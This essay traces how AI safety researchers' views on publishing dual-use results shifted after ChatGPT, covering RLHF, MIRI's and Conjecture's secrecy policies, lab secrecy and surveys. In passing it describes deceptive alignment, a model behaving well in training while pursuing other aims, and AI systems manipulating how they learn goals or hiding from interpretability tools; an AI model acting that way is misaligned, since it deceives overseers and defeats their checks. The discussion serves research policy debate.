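# How AI safety researchers' attitudes to publishing changed after ChatGPT

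## Why would a safety researcher hold back results?

AI safety research aims to make artificial intelligence systems safe, while capabilities research aims to increase what they can do in general. Safety research includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its makers intend), interpretability (studying the computations inside a system) and evaluation (testing what a system can do and how it behaves). Scientists in most fields routinely publish their results, and many AI safety researchers have always done so. But before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some withheld results because they feared helping others build dangerous AI sooner. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in California, made this its official policy in 2018. Commercial investment in AI grew quickly after ChatGPT, and many researchers concluded that their papers made little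 difference to the speed of progress. Others still think that some results should stay secret.

### One result, two uses

Researchers may worry about publishing safety results because the results are often useful for more than safety. One example is a method for making language models follow instructions. After its initial training, a language model predicts how a text will continue, which is not the same as doing what a user asks. In March 2022, OpenAI's alignment team published a way to address this in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022). The team hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good responses and to rank the outputs of OpenAI's model GPT-3. The team trained GPT-3 to imitate the examples, trained a second model to predict the rankings, and then adjusted GPT-3 so that its outputs scored well with the second model.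 Researchers call this technique reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

The method worked as a safety technique. On tasks where the answer should come only from a text that the user supplies, the new model, InstructGPT, made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. The method also made a better product. The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times larger. Ouyang and colleagues noted that a model that follows its user's intentions better is also easier to misuse, which is a further drawback, separate from any effect on the pace of progress.

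In *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* (2023), alignment researcher Charlie Steiner argues that alignment is itself a kind of capability. A very clever system is useless to its owner if it does not do what the owner wants, so people with no interest in safety will want alignment too. Other safety work has a second use because it supplies a part that many projects need. For example, someone may study robustness, the ability to cope with unusual inputs, as one step in a plan for alignment, and an engineer can use the result without the rest of the plan. *Defining alignment research* gives interpretability as another example, because techniques for inspecting a model's reasoning can also draw more capable behaviour out of it.

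Researchers disagree about how much safety research has this double character. Two of them argued about it in January 2023, in the comments under *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said that whole areas don't have it, including anomaly detection, the search for hidden behaviours planted in a model, and most work on resistance to deliberately misleading inputs. Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, replied that unreliability keeps businesses from using AI, so any robustness work that succeeds in practice makes AI products more valuable. They disagreed partly because Hendrycks was talking about general performance, as measured by standard accuracy tests, while Christiano was talking about commercial value, which can bring in investment even when a model is no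 more capable than before.

### The vocabulary of the debate

Spillover is the unintended help that safety research gives to AI capabilities. The AI Safety Book's chapter *Safety and General Capabilities* uses the more common phrase "capabilities externalities" and advises researchers to speed up safety relative to capabilities. Marginal spillover is the extra capabilities progress that one more researcher or publication causes, compared with what would have happened anyway. Suppose every AI company adopts a trick from a safety paper, but one of them would have found and shared the same trick a month later. The paper's spillover is large, but its marginal spillover is just the progress gained from having the trick a month earlier.

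Timelines are estimates of how long it will be until AI systems become powerful enough to be very dangerous. Researchers who held back results mainly worried that publishing would accelerate or shorten timelines, meaning that it would make such systems arrive sooner.

The community also has its own word, exfohazard, for information that is harmful if it spreads beyond those who hold it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, introduced it in *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*. His example is a cheap way to make nuclear weapons out of household materials. Knowing it would not hurt the average person and might even profit them, but society would much rather nobody knew it than everybody did. Yudkowsky wanted to keep the older word, infohazard, for information that a person would rather not hear for their own sake, such as the ending of a novel they are halfway through.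 A new, cheaper way of training AI would be an exfohazard by this definition, at least to anyone who thinks faster progress is dangerous, because the engineer who learns it gains while everyone shares the risk.

### Who the researchers are

AI safety is a small field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that it had roughly 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. "The community", as its members call it, is a looser group that overlaps with this workforce. Many of its members came to the subject through effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, or through LessWrong, a site Yudkowsky founded for discussing human rationality that became the main venue for arguments about AI risk. In late 2020 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much of the field, surveyed about 200 people to learn what had drawn them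 into work on humanity's long-term future. Its stated goal was to increase the number of people doing such work. The foundation chose whom to invite, so the results describe its own circle better than the field as a whole.

Many in this community expect advanced AI to be catastrophic by default, even if nobody sets out to build a malicious system. They think it is easier to make a very powerful system than one that reliably pursues its makers' goals, so the powerful system will come first unless people make a special effort. Leake (2024), in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, adds that far more people, with far more money, are trying to build superintelligence of any kind than are trying to build an aligned one. Someone who accepts both claims would expect a published idea to help mostly people who are not trying to build an aligned system.

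Others in the same community are much less sure of the danger. One of the main fears is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing some other aim. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, considers it an open empirical question whether this would persist despite simple countermeasures, and thinks the existing arguments cannot justify 90% confidence rather than 50%. Some of the community also works inside the industry. The instruction-following work came from a safety team at OpenAI, one of the frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models).

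### The trade-off

Christiano's exchange with Hendrycks produced a compact statement of what a researcher has to weigh. In the comments under *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, he proposed judging work by a difference:

value = safety progress − X × acceleration of timelines

X is an exchange rate. It stands for how much safety progress one would give up to avoid one unit of acceleration.

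Two hypothetical projects, with invented numbers, illustrate the tradeoff between making AI safer and speeding up its development. Project A is a tool for reading a model's internal reasoning. It yields 12 units of safety progress, but engineers also use it to improve their models, which brings dangerous AI 3 days closer. Project B is a test for one kind of bad behaviour. It yields 3 units of safety progress and doesn't bring dangerous AI any closer.

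| X (units of safety per day) | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 − 6 = 6 | 3 |
| 3.5 | 12 − 10.5 = 1.5 | 3 |
| 5 | 12 − 15 = −3 | 3 |

Project A stops being a better use of the researcher's time than B when X reaches 3, and it does net harm once X passes 4. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about the tool and still disagree about whether anyone should build it.

Hendrycks described the underlying goal differently, as improving the ratio of safety to capabilities. Unlike a difference, a strict ratio ranks a project with no capabilities spillover above every project with some, however little the first project achieves. Christiano rejected that result, saying he would rather have 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities than 1 unit of safety and none of capabilities, where a unit is whatever takes a similar amount of labour to discover. If one unit of capabilities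 counts as one unit of acceleration, his preference implies that X is below 9.

Hendrycks did not want researchers to calculate ratios case by case either. He expected them to talk themselves into accepting too much spillover, because they are uncertain about the effects of their work, compete with one another, and have every motive to think well of their own projects. His rule was to aim for as little spillover as possible. The point about motives is a good one, since the person estimating the acceleration is usually the one who wants to do the research. Christiano thought the rule would sacrifice too much useful safety work, because much of that work consists of fixing problems that AI products have today, which nearly always helps the products. He also complained that he had seen no reasonable rough calculation to support so much concern about spillover.

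The right value for X depends on what people would do with the extra time. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano gives several reasons for a low value, at least in the years when he worked on RLHF. People did very little work on reducing AI risk in a typical week of 2018, so losing a week mattered little. He expects most of the effective safety work to happen later, when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous. Holding a technique back can also create an overhang, which is capability that existing models or hardware would allow but nobody has yet drawn out. Progress is then slower for a while and more abrupt afterwards, which he thinks cancels most of the benefit of the delay. Someone who starts from Leake's premises, that safety research is in a race it has to win and is already behind, will set X much higher.

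Both terms in the formula should also count only what publishing adds to what would have happened anyway. If a frontier lab would soon have found Project A's tool by itself, the capabilities benefit of publishing might fall from three days to half a day, but safety researchers would probably have had the tool soon as well. If both figures fall to a sixth, the project is worth 2 − 0.5X, which still turns negative at X = 4. "Someone else would have done it" helps the case for a project only if it is truer of the capabilities benefit than of the safety benefit. This has mattered in arguments about RLHF. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, recalled in the comments on Christiano's post that defenders of RLHF had told him the work would probably not have happened without them. Anyone who claims credit for the safety gains for that reason also has to accept responsibility for the acceleration.

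### Doing, publishing and releasing

A piece of research involves up to three decisions: whether to do the work, whether to publish it, and whether to release a product built on it. People who argue about spillover often treat these as one decision, but each has its own effect on timelines, and different people often make them.

Some of the harm may come from doing the research at all, before anyone decides whether to publish it. A researcher at a frontier lab gives the result to a company that builds powerful AI even if it is never published, while an independent researcher's unpublished result may affect nobody. Steiner still sees little case for doing research and then hiding it. He argues that if it would be bad for other people to know something, researchers should usually not look for it, but he makes an exception for those who find something surprising along the way.

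Publishing lets more people use a result and brings the author money and prestige, which support more research. Steiner thought that secrecy mainly benefits those who are already ahead and don't want rivals to catch up, and that hoarded results quickly lose their value. He expected this to be his most disputed claim, and thought that both MIRI and the frontier lab Anthropic had hoped for too much from their unpublished work. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues that any decision about publishing needs to consider who will receive the idea and what they will do with it.

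Releasing a system is a separate decision from publishing the research behind it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in the January 2023 interview that the model underlying ChatGPT had been available to software developers for about ten months before the chatbot came out. The paper on instruction-following had been public since March 2022. In November 2022, OpenAI added a simple chat window that anyone could use for free. According to Christiano, Anthropic had trained a very similar conversational system long before and used it for research, but deliberately did not publicize it, even though a demonstration would have helped the company raise money.

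Hendrycks and Christiano drew different lessons from this. Hendrycks traced the damage to the research, arguing that the alignment team's work on InstructGPT had made ChatGPT arrive far earlier than it otherwise would have, and that ChatGPT had spurred Google to compete and drawn billions into AI. Christiano wanted critics to object to labs generating hype rather than to safety research that makes a product workable. His distinction is a sound way to assign blame, but it is less useful to a researcher deciding whether to publish. Researchers can't control what companies will later release, so they have to count the likely releases among the effects of the paper.

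## How secretive was safety research before ChatGPT?

Most safety researchers published their work before ChatGPT. A few organizations made secrecy a rule, and MIRI was the best known of them. In November 2018 it announced a "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, under which most of its results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, MIRI was the first AI research organization to stop openly publishing all its findings.

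### MIRI's reasons

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, explained the policy in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, a post he wrote with colleagues. MIRI had begun a new research programme in 2017 and wanted to hire engineers for it. Modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, in which a program repeatedly makes small changes to a model's parameters to reduce its errors. This works well, but even the people who make these systems struggle to understand them. MIRI hoped to find a different foundation for AI that would be easier to understand and control from the start. Soares described this aim but said that MIRI would not share the technical details any time soon.

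He also wanted "deconfusion", his term for being able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. At ten, he was puzzled that eight plus infinity could still be infinity. By twenty, he had learned the better concepts mathematicians had worked out, and it no longer puzzled him. He thought that AI researchers, himself included, were still confused in this way about what it means to aim a powerful system at a goal.

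Soares gave five reasons for the policy, three of which had nothing to do with dangerous information: MIRI was in a hurry, its half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders, and explaining them took time and attention away from research. He compared MIRI's work to that of Michael Faraday, who recorded his intuitions about electricity and magnetism in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed those intuitions in a few equations. Soares thought most scientists could skip the notes and wait for the equations. But the comparison also counts against his policy, because Maxwell found the equations by reading Faraday's work, which he could not have done if Faraday had kept it private.

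The two remaining reasons did concern danger. Soares thought it reasonable to worry that a better understanding of alignment would also help people build more capable AI. He added that this worry was slowing the research, because many of MIRI's researchers avoided ideas until they had thought through how those ideas might affect capabilities. Under the new policy they could tell a colleague about an idea first and decide later whether it was safe to publish, which helped even when the fear turned out to be silly.

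Some of the fears were probably excessive. Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, recalled in the same post that MIRI had "tried paranoidly" to make sure its work on logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it. Logical induction is a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Salamon noted that the work involved no practical engineering.

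MIRI had some evidence that secrecy helped people think. It held closed retreats and set aside closed rooms, where everyone knew that nothing would leave the group without a slow approval process and everyone's active support. Researchers reported that they thought more freely and brainstormed more widely there. However, some of the freedom they felt at the closed retreats may have come from being on a retreat rather than from the secrecy. In *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), MIRI reported that small research retreats in general seemed to lead to unusually productive conversations. Staff who spent the pandemic living and working together in quiet rural areas also felt that their research went faster.

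Soares expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit researchers, get feedback from outsiders and persuade donors that its work was worth funding. MIRI would also be less able to help researchers elsewhere who cared about the same problems, which he considered a real drawback. MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier because of these drawbacks, but by 2018 it had more money and had decided to leave outreach to others. Soares still expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research significantly overall.

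### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

Soares thought that MIRI's research might help advance AI capabilities, and he used two comparisons to explain why he couldn't tell whether it would.

One was interval arithmetic. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, which causes rounding errors. Ordinary computer arithmetic might give the square root of 2 as 1.414 without indicating how far off that is. Interval arithmetic gives a lower and an upper bound, such as 1.414 and 1.415, and guarantees that the true value lies between them. This makes arithmetic more trustworthy, but not faster. If MIRI's insights turned out to be like this, Soares wanted to spread them as widely as possible, so that the people building AI would use them.

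The other comparison was to probability theory. Nobody can sort cat pictures with probability theory alone, and an engineer can write a program that sorts them while hardly thinking about probability. Yet probability and statistics were central to the discovery of machine learning, and researchers still use them to understand their algorithms. If MIRI's insights were like this, they might eventually lead to more powerful AI in ways nobody could foresee. In that case, Soares was much less sure that publishing them widely would do any good.

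Soares thought it very hard to know in advance whether an insight would prove harmful, because the important consequences might take five or ten years to appear. He therefore favoured holding results back, possibly for a very long time. A weakness of this argument is that it applies to almost any basic research, since nobody can prove that an idea will never have a harmful use. Soares acknowledged that the longer MIRI waited, the less time others would have to build on a result and the more likely they were to waste effort rediscovering it.

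Soares also made a concession that became important later. He said the danger would matter less if deep learning, the use of gradient descent to train large neural networks, was already close to producing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. A new theory of the foundations would then have little time to influence capabilities, and would matter mostly for any help it gave in making deep-learning systems safe. In 2018, many people at MIRI thought short timelines to AGI were at least plausible, but there was a lot of disagreement. Soares was uncomfortable with a course of action that would be safe only if timelines were short.

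By this reasoning, someone who comes to expect AGI soon should worry less about publishing basic theory. But a trick that makes today's neural networks train faster can affect capabilities within months. Short timelines don't make publishing it safer, and if anything make it more dangerous, because each week of acceleration takes away a larger share of the remaining time.

### What the closed programme produced

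By the end of 2019, MIRI thought its new programme was making steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. In MIRI's 2020 update, Soares wrote that the effort had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky, who led MIRI, no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, whether the subject was too hard, or whether the underlying theory was wrong. Some of the staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved to new projects. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) told supporters that there had been less concrete progress than expected and that MIRI was scaling the work back.

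MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan, while supporting its older research on a smaller scale. In 2023 it shifted its emphasis to policy and public communication, aiming to get governments to agree to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than people. Its leaders no longer expected technical research to succeed in time. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee said that an ambitious research push in "2020/2021" had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. This was a personal opinion, and the dates leave some doubt about whether the employee meant the programme that began in 2017.

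The failure is weak evidence about whether secrecy was a mistake. Ambitious theoretical projects often fail even when their work is public, and Soares did not list secrecy among the possible causes. But he had expected secrecy to make the research significantly faster, and he gave up partly because the research was going too slowly. It might have been even slower without the policy.

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios in 2018 that MIRI's decision would be useful if only because other researchers would see the consequences. They have learned very little from it, since MIRI never released the technical details. Outsiders can't tell whether a reader would have noticed a flaw in the theory years earlier, or whether the results would have helped anyone build more capable AI, which was the danger the policy was supposed to prevent.

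### Conjecture's written rules

MIRI explained why it kept secrets but said little publicly about how. Conjecture, an AI safety start-up led by Connor Leahy, published a full set of internal rules for keeping secrets in 2022. It wanted outsiders to be able to hold it to those rules, and it hoped other organizations would adopt similar ones so that they could share sensitive work with one another.

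Conjecture started from nearly the opposite assumption from the one in Soares's concession. It thought AGI was not many years away and concluded that secrecy was urgent. The two positions are compatible because they concern different kinds of information. Soares worried about deep theory that might take years to have any effect. Conjecture experimented on large models, and its main examples of dangerous information were code, techniques and theories that make neural networks train faster. It even wanted to conceal its interest in techniques that others had already published, in case the attention led more people to use them. Short timelines also made secrecy easier in one respect, since a secret is easier to keep for a month than for ten years.

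The company assigned every project to one of three levels.

| Level | Who may know | What it takes to open it up |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named individuals on a written list | Everyone on the project and the coordinator must agree to make it private |
| Private | Named groups, such as Conjecture and another safety organization | Everyone on the project must agree to make it public, along with a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
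| Public | Anyone | Already open |

Leahy was the coordinator and had access to every secret and private project. Any employee could ask him to make a new project secret, and he had to justify refusing. A technical or conceptual project was supposed to start out secret if it could conceivably advance AI capabilities. Conjecture was still choosing the trusted outsiders when it published the rules, and its suggestions included Yudkowsky and Christiano.

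The company kept secrets from its own staff because a leak becomes more likely as more people know the secrets. If 30 people know them all, and each independently has a 95% chance of keeping them, the chance that nobody leaks is about 21% (0.95^30). At 99% per person it is 74%, and at 90% only 4%. If just five people know, each with a 95% chance, it is about 77%. The company therefore made rules that employees should share information only with people who needed it, and in conversation rather than in writing where possible.

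Conjecture said it would dismiss anyone who leaked deliberately, including senior managers. It wanted people to report accidental leaks quickly and promised to be lenient about them. It also advised employees not to brag about secret projects to romantic partners, and to remember that an online document may preserve deleted text. The company recognized that secrecy could be lonely, since many of its staff were young immigrants who socialized mostly with their colleagues, and two employees volunteered as confidants.

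Readers who commented thought the rules might be too slow. One warned that consulting outsiders could turn a decision that should take days into one that took months, and proposed deadlines for the coordinator's answers. The same reader worried that Leahy would have nobody to discuss strategy with, because nobody else would know everything he knew. Another pointed out that requiring unanimous agreement made a secret harder to release as more people learned it. The rules were also mostly about procedure, and apart from the examples about training networks faster, they gave employees little help in deciding whether an idea was dangerous.

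### Why most work stayed public

Neither organization was typical, and both were small compared with the whole field. Computer scientists routinely posted their papers online, and safety researchers generally did the same. Before ChatGPT came out, OpenAI posted its paper on instruction-following, Anthropic published research on interpretability and on training models to be helpful and harmless, and university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley published as other academics do.

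Even MIRI kept publishing some of its work. Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, had agreed with MIRI that his research would be public by default, because he wanted to work with the wider machine learning community. In 2020 he published a survey of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI. MIRI's 2020 update listed other public work from that year, including new mathematical theories of agency and of reasoning under uncertainty. Stuart Armstrong, a research associate, wrote a paper with three DeepMind researchers on how AI systems can manipulate the process by which they learn their goals. MIRI cautioned that its public work was not representative of its research, most of which remained closed.

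The frontier labs were not completely open either. OpenAI's charter said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing in future, and Clark told Axios in 2018 that the company was still in the early stages of acting on this. In September 2021, a participant in an online chat with Yudkowsky said that DeepMind and OpenAI probably did not publish everything.

Yudkowsky wanted researchers to publish much less. In the chat transcript *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he described the time left before AGI as a shared resource that researchers were using up to advance their careers. A researcher can keep a result quiet, announce it, write a paper explaining it, release the code, or release the trained model. Each step helps other people more and brings the researcher more prestige. Yudkowsky wanted DeepMind to let people work in small closed groups and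 still earn promotions for discoveries they never published.

He thought it would be too late to start keeping secrets once AGI was obviously close. By then almost everything needed to build it would be public, and a competitor might need only three more months to catch up. Making AGI safe would take longer than that, so whoever got there first would need a bigger lead. His complaint is also good evidence that safety-minded researchers at the labs could not normally keep their results secret at the time without harming their careers, because otherwise he would have had little reason to ask for this.

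### Early objections to secrecy

MIRI's policy met some resistance as soon as it appeared. In the discussion of Soares's post on LessWrong, one reader who was planning a dissertation on how to limit what AI systems do expected to duplicate work that MIRI had already finished. Another thought that many of the people who would make the important breakthroughs had not yet entered the field and would need MIRI's papers to learn from, and suggested putting even rough notes online once MIRI was confident that they were safe. A third called the policy very bad for building up the field, but reasonable for an organization that cared only about progress on its own research.

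LessWrong readers raised deeper objections in 2021, when they discussed the transcript of Yudkowsky's chat. One commenter anticipated Steiner's view that researchers should usually avoid work whose results would have to stay secret. The commenter also thought that keeping partial solutions secret made sense only for a group that expected to solve the whole problem without outside help or criticism. An organization that had gathered the best minds in the world, as the Manhattan Project did, might be able to do that, but no AI safety organization was anywhere near that position.

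Another reader replied that a safety result could be dangerous even if it did nothing for capabilities. If someone solved part of alignment but not deceptive alignment, a company that did not take deception seriously might mistake the partial solution for a complete one and go ahead with a system it would otherwise have held back. The first commenter suggested publishing the solution with a clear account of its flaws. The reader doubted this would help, because such a company would ignore the warning.

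They did agree on some things. The reader who defended caution still expected sharing to be best in most cases, and could not imagine keeping real progress secret from everyone, though it might sometimes make sense to tell only 5 or 20 people at first. The critic thought secrecy could become valuable near the end, when one organization might plausibly find a complete solution or build such a powerful system by itself, but did not think anyone had reached that point in 2021.

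## What changed after ChatGPT, and how well documented is the shift?

Within three months of ChatGPT's release, Microsoft had added a similar chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and Google had announced one called Bard. In a March 2023 review, *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues noted that within a year Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI and Google had invested $300 million in Anthropic, another AI start-up. They expected new companies to join the race to AGI every year. Microsoft's investment equalled about $25 million for each of the roughly 400 people who, by McAleese's estimate, worked full-time on AI safety in 2022.

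According to the usual account, many safety researchers concluded from sums like these that holding back their own papers would not slow anything down. Meanwhile, the frontier labs began to hold back more of their research. The labs' secrecy is much better documented than the change in safety researchers' attitudes.

### The labs explained less about their models

When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it published the number of parameters and described the training data. When it introduced GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld both, along with the architecture, training method, hardware, and computing power used. It cited competition and safety.

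Other labs were moving the same way. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, suggested in an interview with TIME magazine that the industry might have to stop publishing its findings openly. Wasil and colleagues quote him comparing some people in the field to experimentalists who don't realize they are holding dangerous material. A year earlier, DeepMind had itself published a paper, known as Chinchilla, on how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data. Wasil and colleagues thought this paper might have increased the number of groups able to build powerful language models.

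Anthropic stated in early 2023 that it rarely published capabilities research because it did not want to speed up AI progress. It thought safety research could also speed up progress, so it weighed the expected safety benefit of each release against that risk. It had a formal review for difficult cases.

In April 2025, current and former researchers at Google DeepMind told the Financial Times that the company had made publishing harder and could delay strategically important papers on generative AI by six months. In 2026 the frontier labs publish long reports on how their newest models behave in safety tests, but they still don't explain how to build those models.

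Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this secrecy comes from fear of accelerating AI, because a lab that only wanted to beat its rivals would withhold much the same details. How much a lab gave up by keeping quiet is a better sign of its motive. Anthropic kept its chatbot quiet before ChatGPT and so gave up publicity that would have helped it raise money. OpenAI gave up much less by concealing how it trained GPT-4, since it was still selling access to the model.

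As frontier labs publish less, public safety research becomes more useful to companies that are trying to catch up on capabilities. A frontier lab may already know any useful trick in a safety paper, but a smaller company can no longer learn it from the lab's publications and may read about it first in the safety paper.

Wasil and colleagues wanted the labs to be even more careful about what they shared, partly because of the race to build AGI. They imagined 20 labs all within three months of catching up with the leader. Each would feel pressure to neglect safety, and the least careful might be the first to build AGI. If the leading labs shared less, fewer groups would know how to compete. They acknowledged that this would help only if the leaders were fairly responsible. They did not expect secrecy to delay AGI by much, so their case depended mainly on who would build it and under how much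 pressure.

This was advice to companies that build powerful models. Someone could accept all of it and still think an independent interpretability researcher should publish everything. Support for lab secrecy is therefore weak evidence of what people think about publishing safety research.

### Christiano's guess and Cotra's survey

In July 2023 Christiano was running the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team, ARC Evals, tested whether language models were becoming capable enough to be dangerous. That month, in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, he argued that the team should tell the public more about what existing models could do, even if this attracted investment. He believed that most researchers who think about AI safety agreed with him, and possibly even most effective altruists, whom he expected to be among the most sceptical. He cited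 no poll, and said he would doubt his position more if he learned that a majority opposed it.

Christiano's post is also evidence that the older caution was still common. He called his own position controversial among effective altruists. He had met a widespread belief, mainly among people worried about AI taking over, that measuring language models' general capabilities might do harm. ARC Evals was cautious too. Around the start of August 2023, it described some of its tests of GPT-4 and Anthropic's model Claude but left out the transcripts and the details of the agents it had tested, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task step by step.

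A survey two months later gave Christiano's guess some support. *Two New Requests for Proposals* (Cotra, 2023) offered researchers Open Philanthropy funding to study what systems built from language models could do in the real world. Ajeya Cotra, a senior programme officer at the foundation, expected this work to shorten timelines but thought the benefits were larger. Before going ahead, she wanted to know whether other well-informed people would rather stop her.

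She wrote to 47 fairly senior people who had worked full-time on reducing AI risk for several years, and told them that she expected some acceleration. She chose them to cover academics, lab employees, policy specialists, MIRI and other schools of thought. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive overall or leaned that way, four had no idea, and one leaned negative. Even if all 17 non-respondents had been opposed, supporters would have outnumbered opponents by 25 to 18.

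Their first reactions were less favourable. Only 16 of the 30 instinctively liked the idea, and 11 felt torn. Some therefore came to support the plan after thinking about its costs, rather than because they had never worried about acceleration. Most also claimed to have worked out their own opinion. 25 people rated themselves 4 or 5 on a scale from 1 (almost complete deference to others) to 5 (a well-developed independent view).

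Two of the people who felt torn had been close to the earlier debates about secrecy. Soares was one of the four who had no idea. In his published comments, he worried that tests would give people a false sense of security and that nobody had a workable plan for what to do when a model turned out to be dangerous. He did not object that the work would speed up AI. Habryka leaned positive, though he remained confident that slowing AI down was good. He would have disliked a $5 million project to train a frontier model in a large variety of game environments, but he thought experiments under about $1 million were probably worth funding.

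The survey has weaknesses. Cotra chose the respondents herself, they did not answer anonymously, and her employer funded much of the field, so some of them had a reason to give answers she would like. One reader thought an independent party should have run it. She asked about measuring and sharing what models can do, and someone who approved of that might still have wanted to keep a new alignment technique secret.

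### AE Studio's survey

Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, came closer to the question of spillover from safety research. The three worked for AE Studio, a company with an alignment research programme of its own. In spring 2024 they surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all of whom they recruited by posting on LessWrong. They offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response. Two of their statements concerned capabilities:

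- "Alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done."
- "Advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals."

Respondents rated each statement on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They generally disagreed with both, and Berg and colleagues say the answers lean fairly strongly towards seeing the two kinds of work as compatible.

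This is weaker evidence about publishing than it may seem, because both statements are about doing research, not about what to do with the results. MIRI's researchers could have rejected the first statement in 2018, at the height of their secrecy, because they were doing research that they thought might advance capabilities and keeping it to themselves. The first statement is also extreme, since "some probability" includes one chance in a million, and even a researcher who worries a great deal about spillover might accept that risk.

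Berg and colleagues suggest that the disagreement arises because respondents see capabilities research moving so fast that alignment research is unlikely to speed it up much. This is the argument that marginal spillover is negligible, but the two statements do not test it. Respondents could instead have thought that spillover is large but worth accepting, or agreed with Steiner that alignment is itself a kind of capability, so nobody can do much alignment research without some spillover. Enthusiasm for rapid progress is not a plausible reason for most respondents, because over 60% supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically.

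Berg and colleagues also asked respondents to predict how the alignment community as a whole would answer. Respondents wrongly expected their colleagues to see alignment and capabilities work as incompatible. One possible explanation is that the old norm of caution remained after the beliefs behind it had faded, so that researchers who no longer worried about spillover assumed that everyone else still did. But respondents made similar mistakes about other subjects. They thought that their colleagues generally expected AGI within five years, when most did not, and they underestimated how hopeful their colleagues were about making significant progress on alignment before AGI arrived. They seem to have thought the community was more alarmed in every respect than it was, perhaps because the most alarmed people are the most vocal. The mistake about capabilities may therefore have nothing to do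 with an earlier norm.

Some readers doubted that the sample represented the field. In the comments under AE Studio's longer write-up, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, one reader who had found the survey long and given up halfway expected that busy, senior people would not finish a questionnaire from a company few of them knew. AE Studio's donations on behalf of alignment researchers give this doubt some support, since 37 of the 93 went to AI Safety Camp, a programme that helps newcomers try out safety research. The camp was short of money at the time, and one respondent who had heard about the survey through it was unsure whether they had done enough research to count as an alignment researcher.

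AE Studio replied that about 80% of the respondents were receiving funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. Only 7 out of 124 said they were involved with AI Safety Camp, and 18% said they led or helped lead an alignment organization. These figures make it unlikely that beginners dominated the sample.

The absence of MIRI and Conjecture from the list of respondents' employers may matter more for the question of secrecy. Naming an employer was optional, and respondents who did so worked at more than 20 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. MIRI and Conjecture staff may have taken part without naming their employer, but if they stayed away, the survey missed some of the people most likely to defend secrecy.

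### No measurement from before ChatGPT

No one seems to have asked AI safety researchers the same survey question about publishing or spillover both before and after ChatGPT. A single survey from 2023 or 2024 can't show that attitudes changed, so the size and date of the shift are unknown.

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) presents the nearest thing to an earlier measurement, a 2019 survey of 524 machine learning researchers. Of these, 68% thought that AI safety should have a higher priority than it did. The respondents' answers can't be taken as the views of the different, much smaller community in which some people were withholding results.

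More recent polling does not fill the gap. In 2026, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), which wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, polled a panel of 14 researchers on controversial questions in alignment, and then the wider community, which cast 1,444 votes. The findings it wrote up cover topics such as animal suffering and whether deceptive AI systems could hide from interpretability tools, but not publishing or spillover. CaML chose statements to suit its own interests, so the omission does not show that the dispute about secrecy is over.

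### The rules of newer safety groups

Apollo Research, founded in 2023 to work on interpretability and on tests for dangerous behaviour in AI models, wrote special rules for publishing almost immediately. Written policies like these are useful evidence because an organization has to work under them. They suggest that safety researchers had not simply stopped worrying about spillover, since a group founded after ChatGPT would then have had little reason to write them.

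In July of that year, Apollo Research (2023) announced a policy of differential publishing. It would weigh each result's use for safety against its use for capabilities, then decide how widely to share it, from a few people inside Apollo to the general public. Apollo was concerned that bad actors might exploit what it learned about dangerous capabilities, and that its insights into how AI systems work might speed up progress without a proportional gain in safety. Because it could almost never reverse a publication, it promised to err on the side of caution in unclear cases and to review each project at every stage.

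Under Apollo Research's later, even more cautious norms, every new project starts at the highest level of privacy, and anyone who wants to lower that level has to justify it. This is close to MIRI's nondisclosed-by-default policy and stricter than the rule at Conjecture, where a technical project was supposed to start out secret only if it could conceivably advance capabilities.

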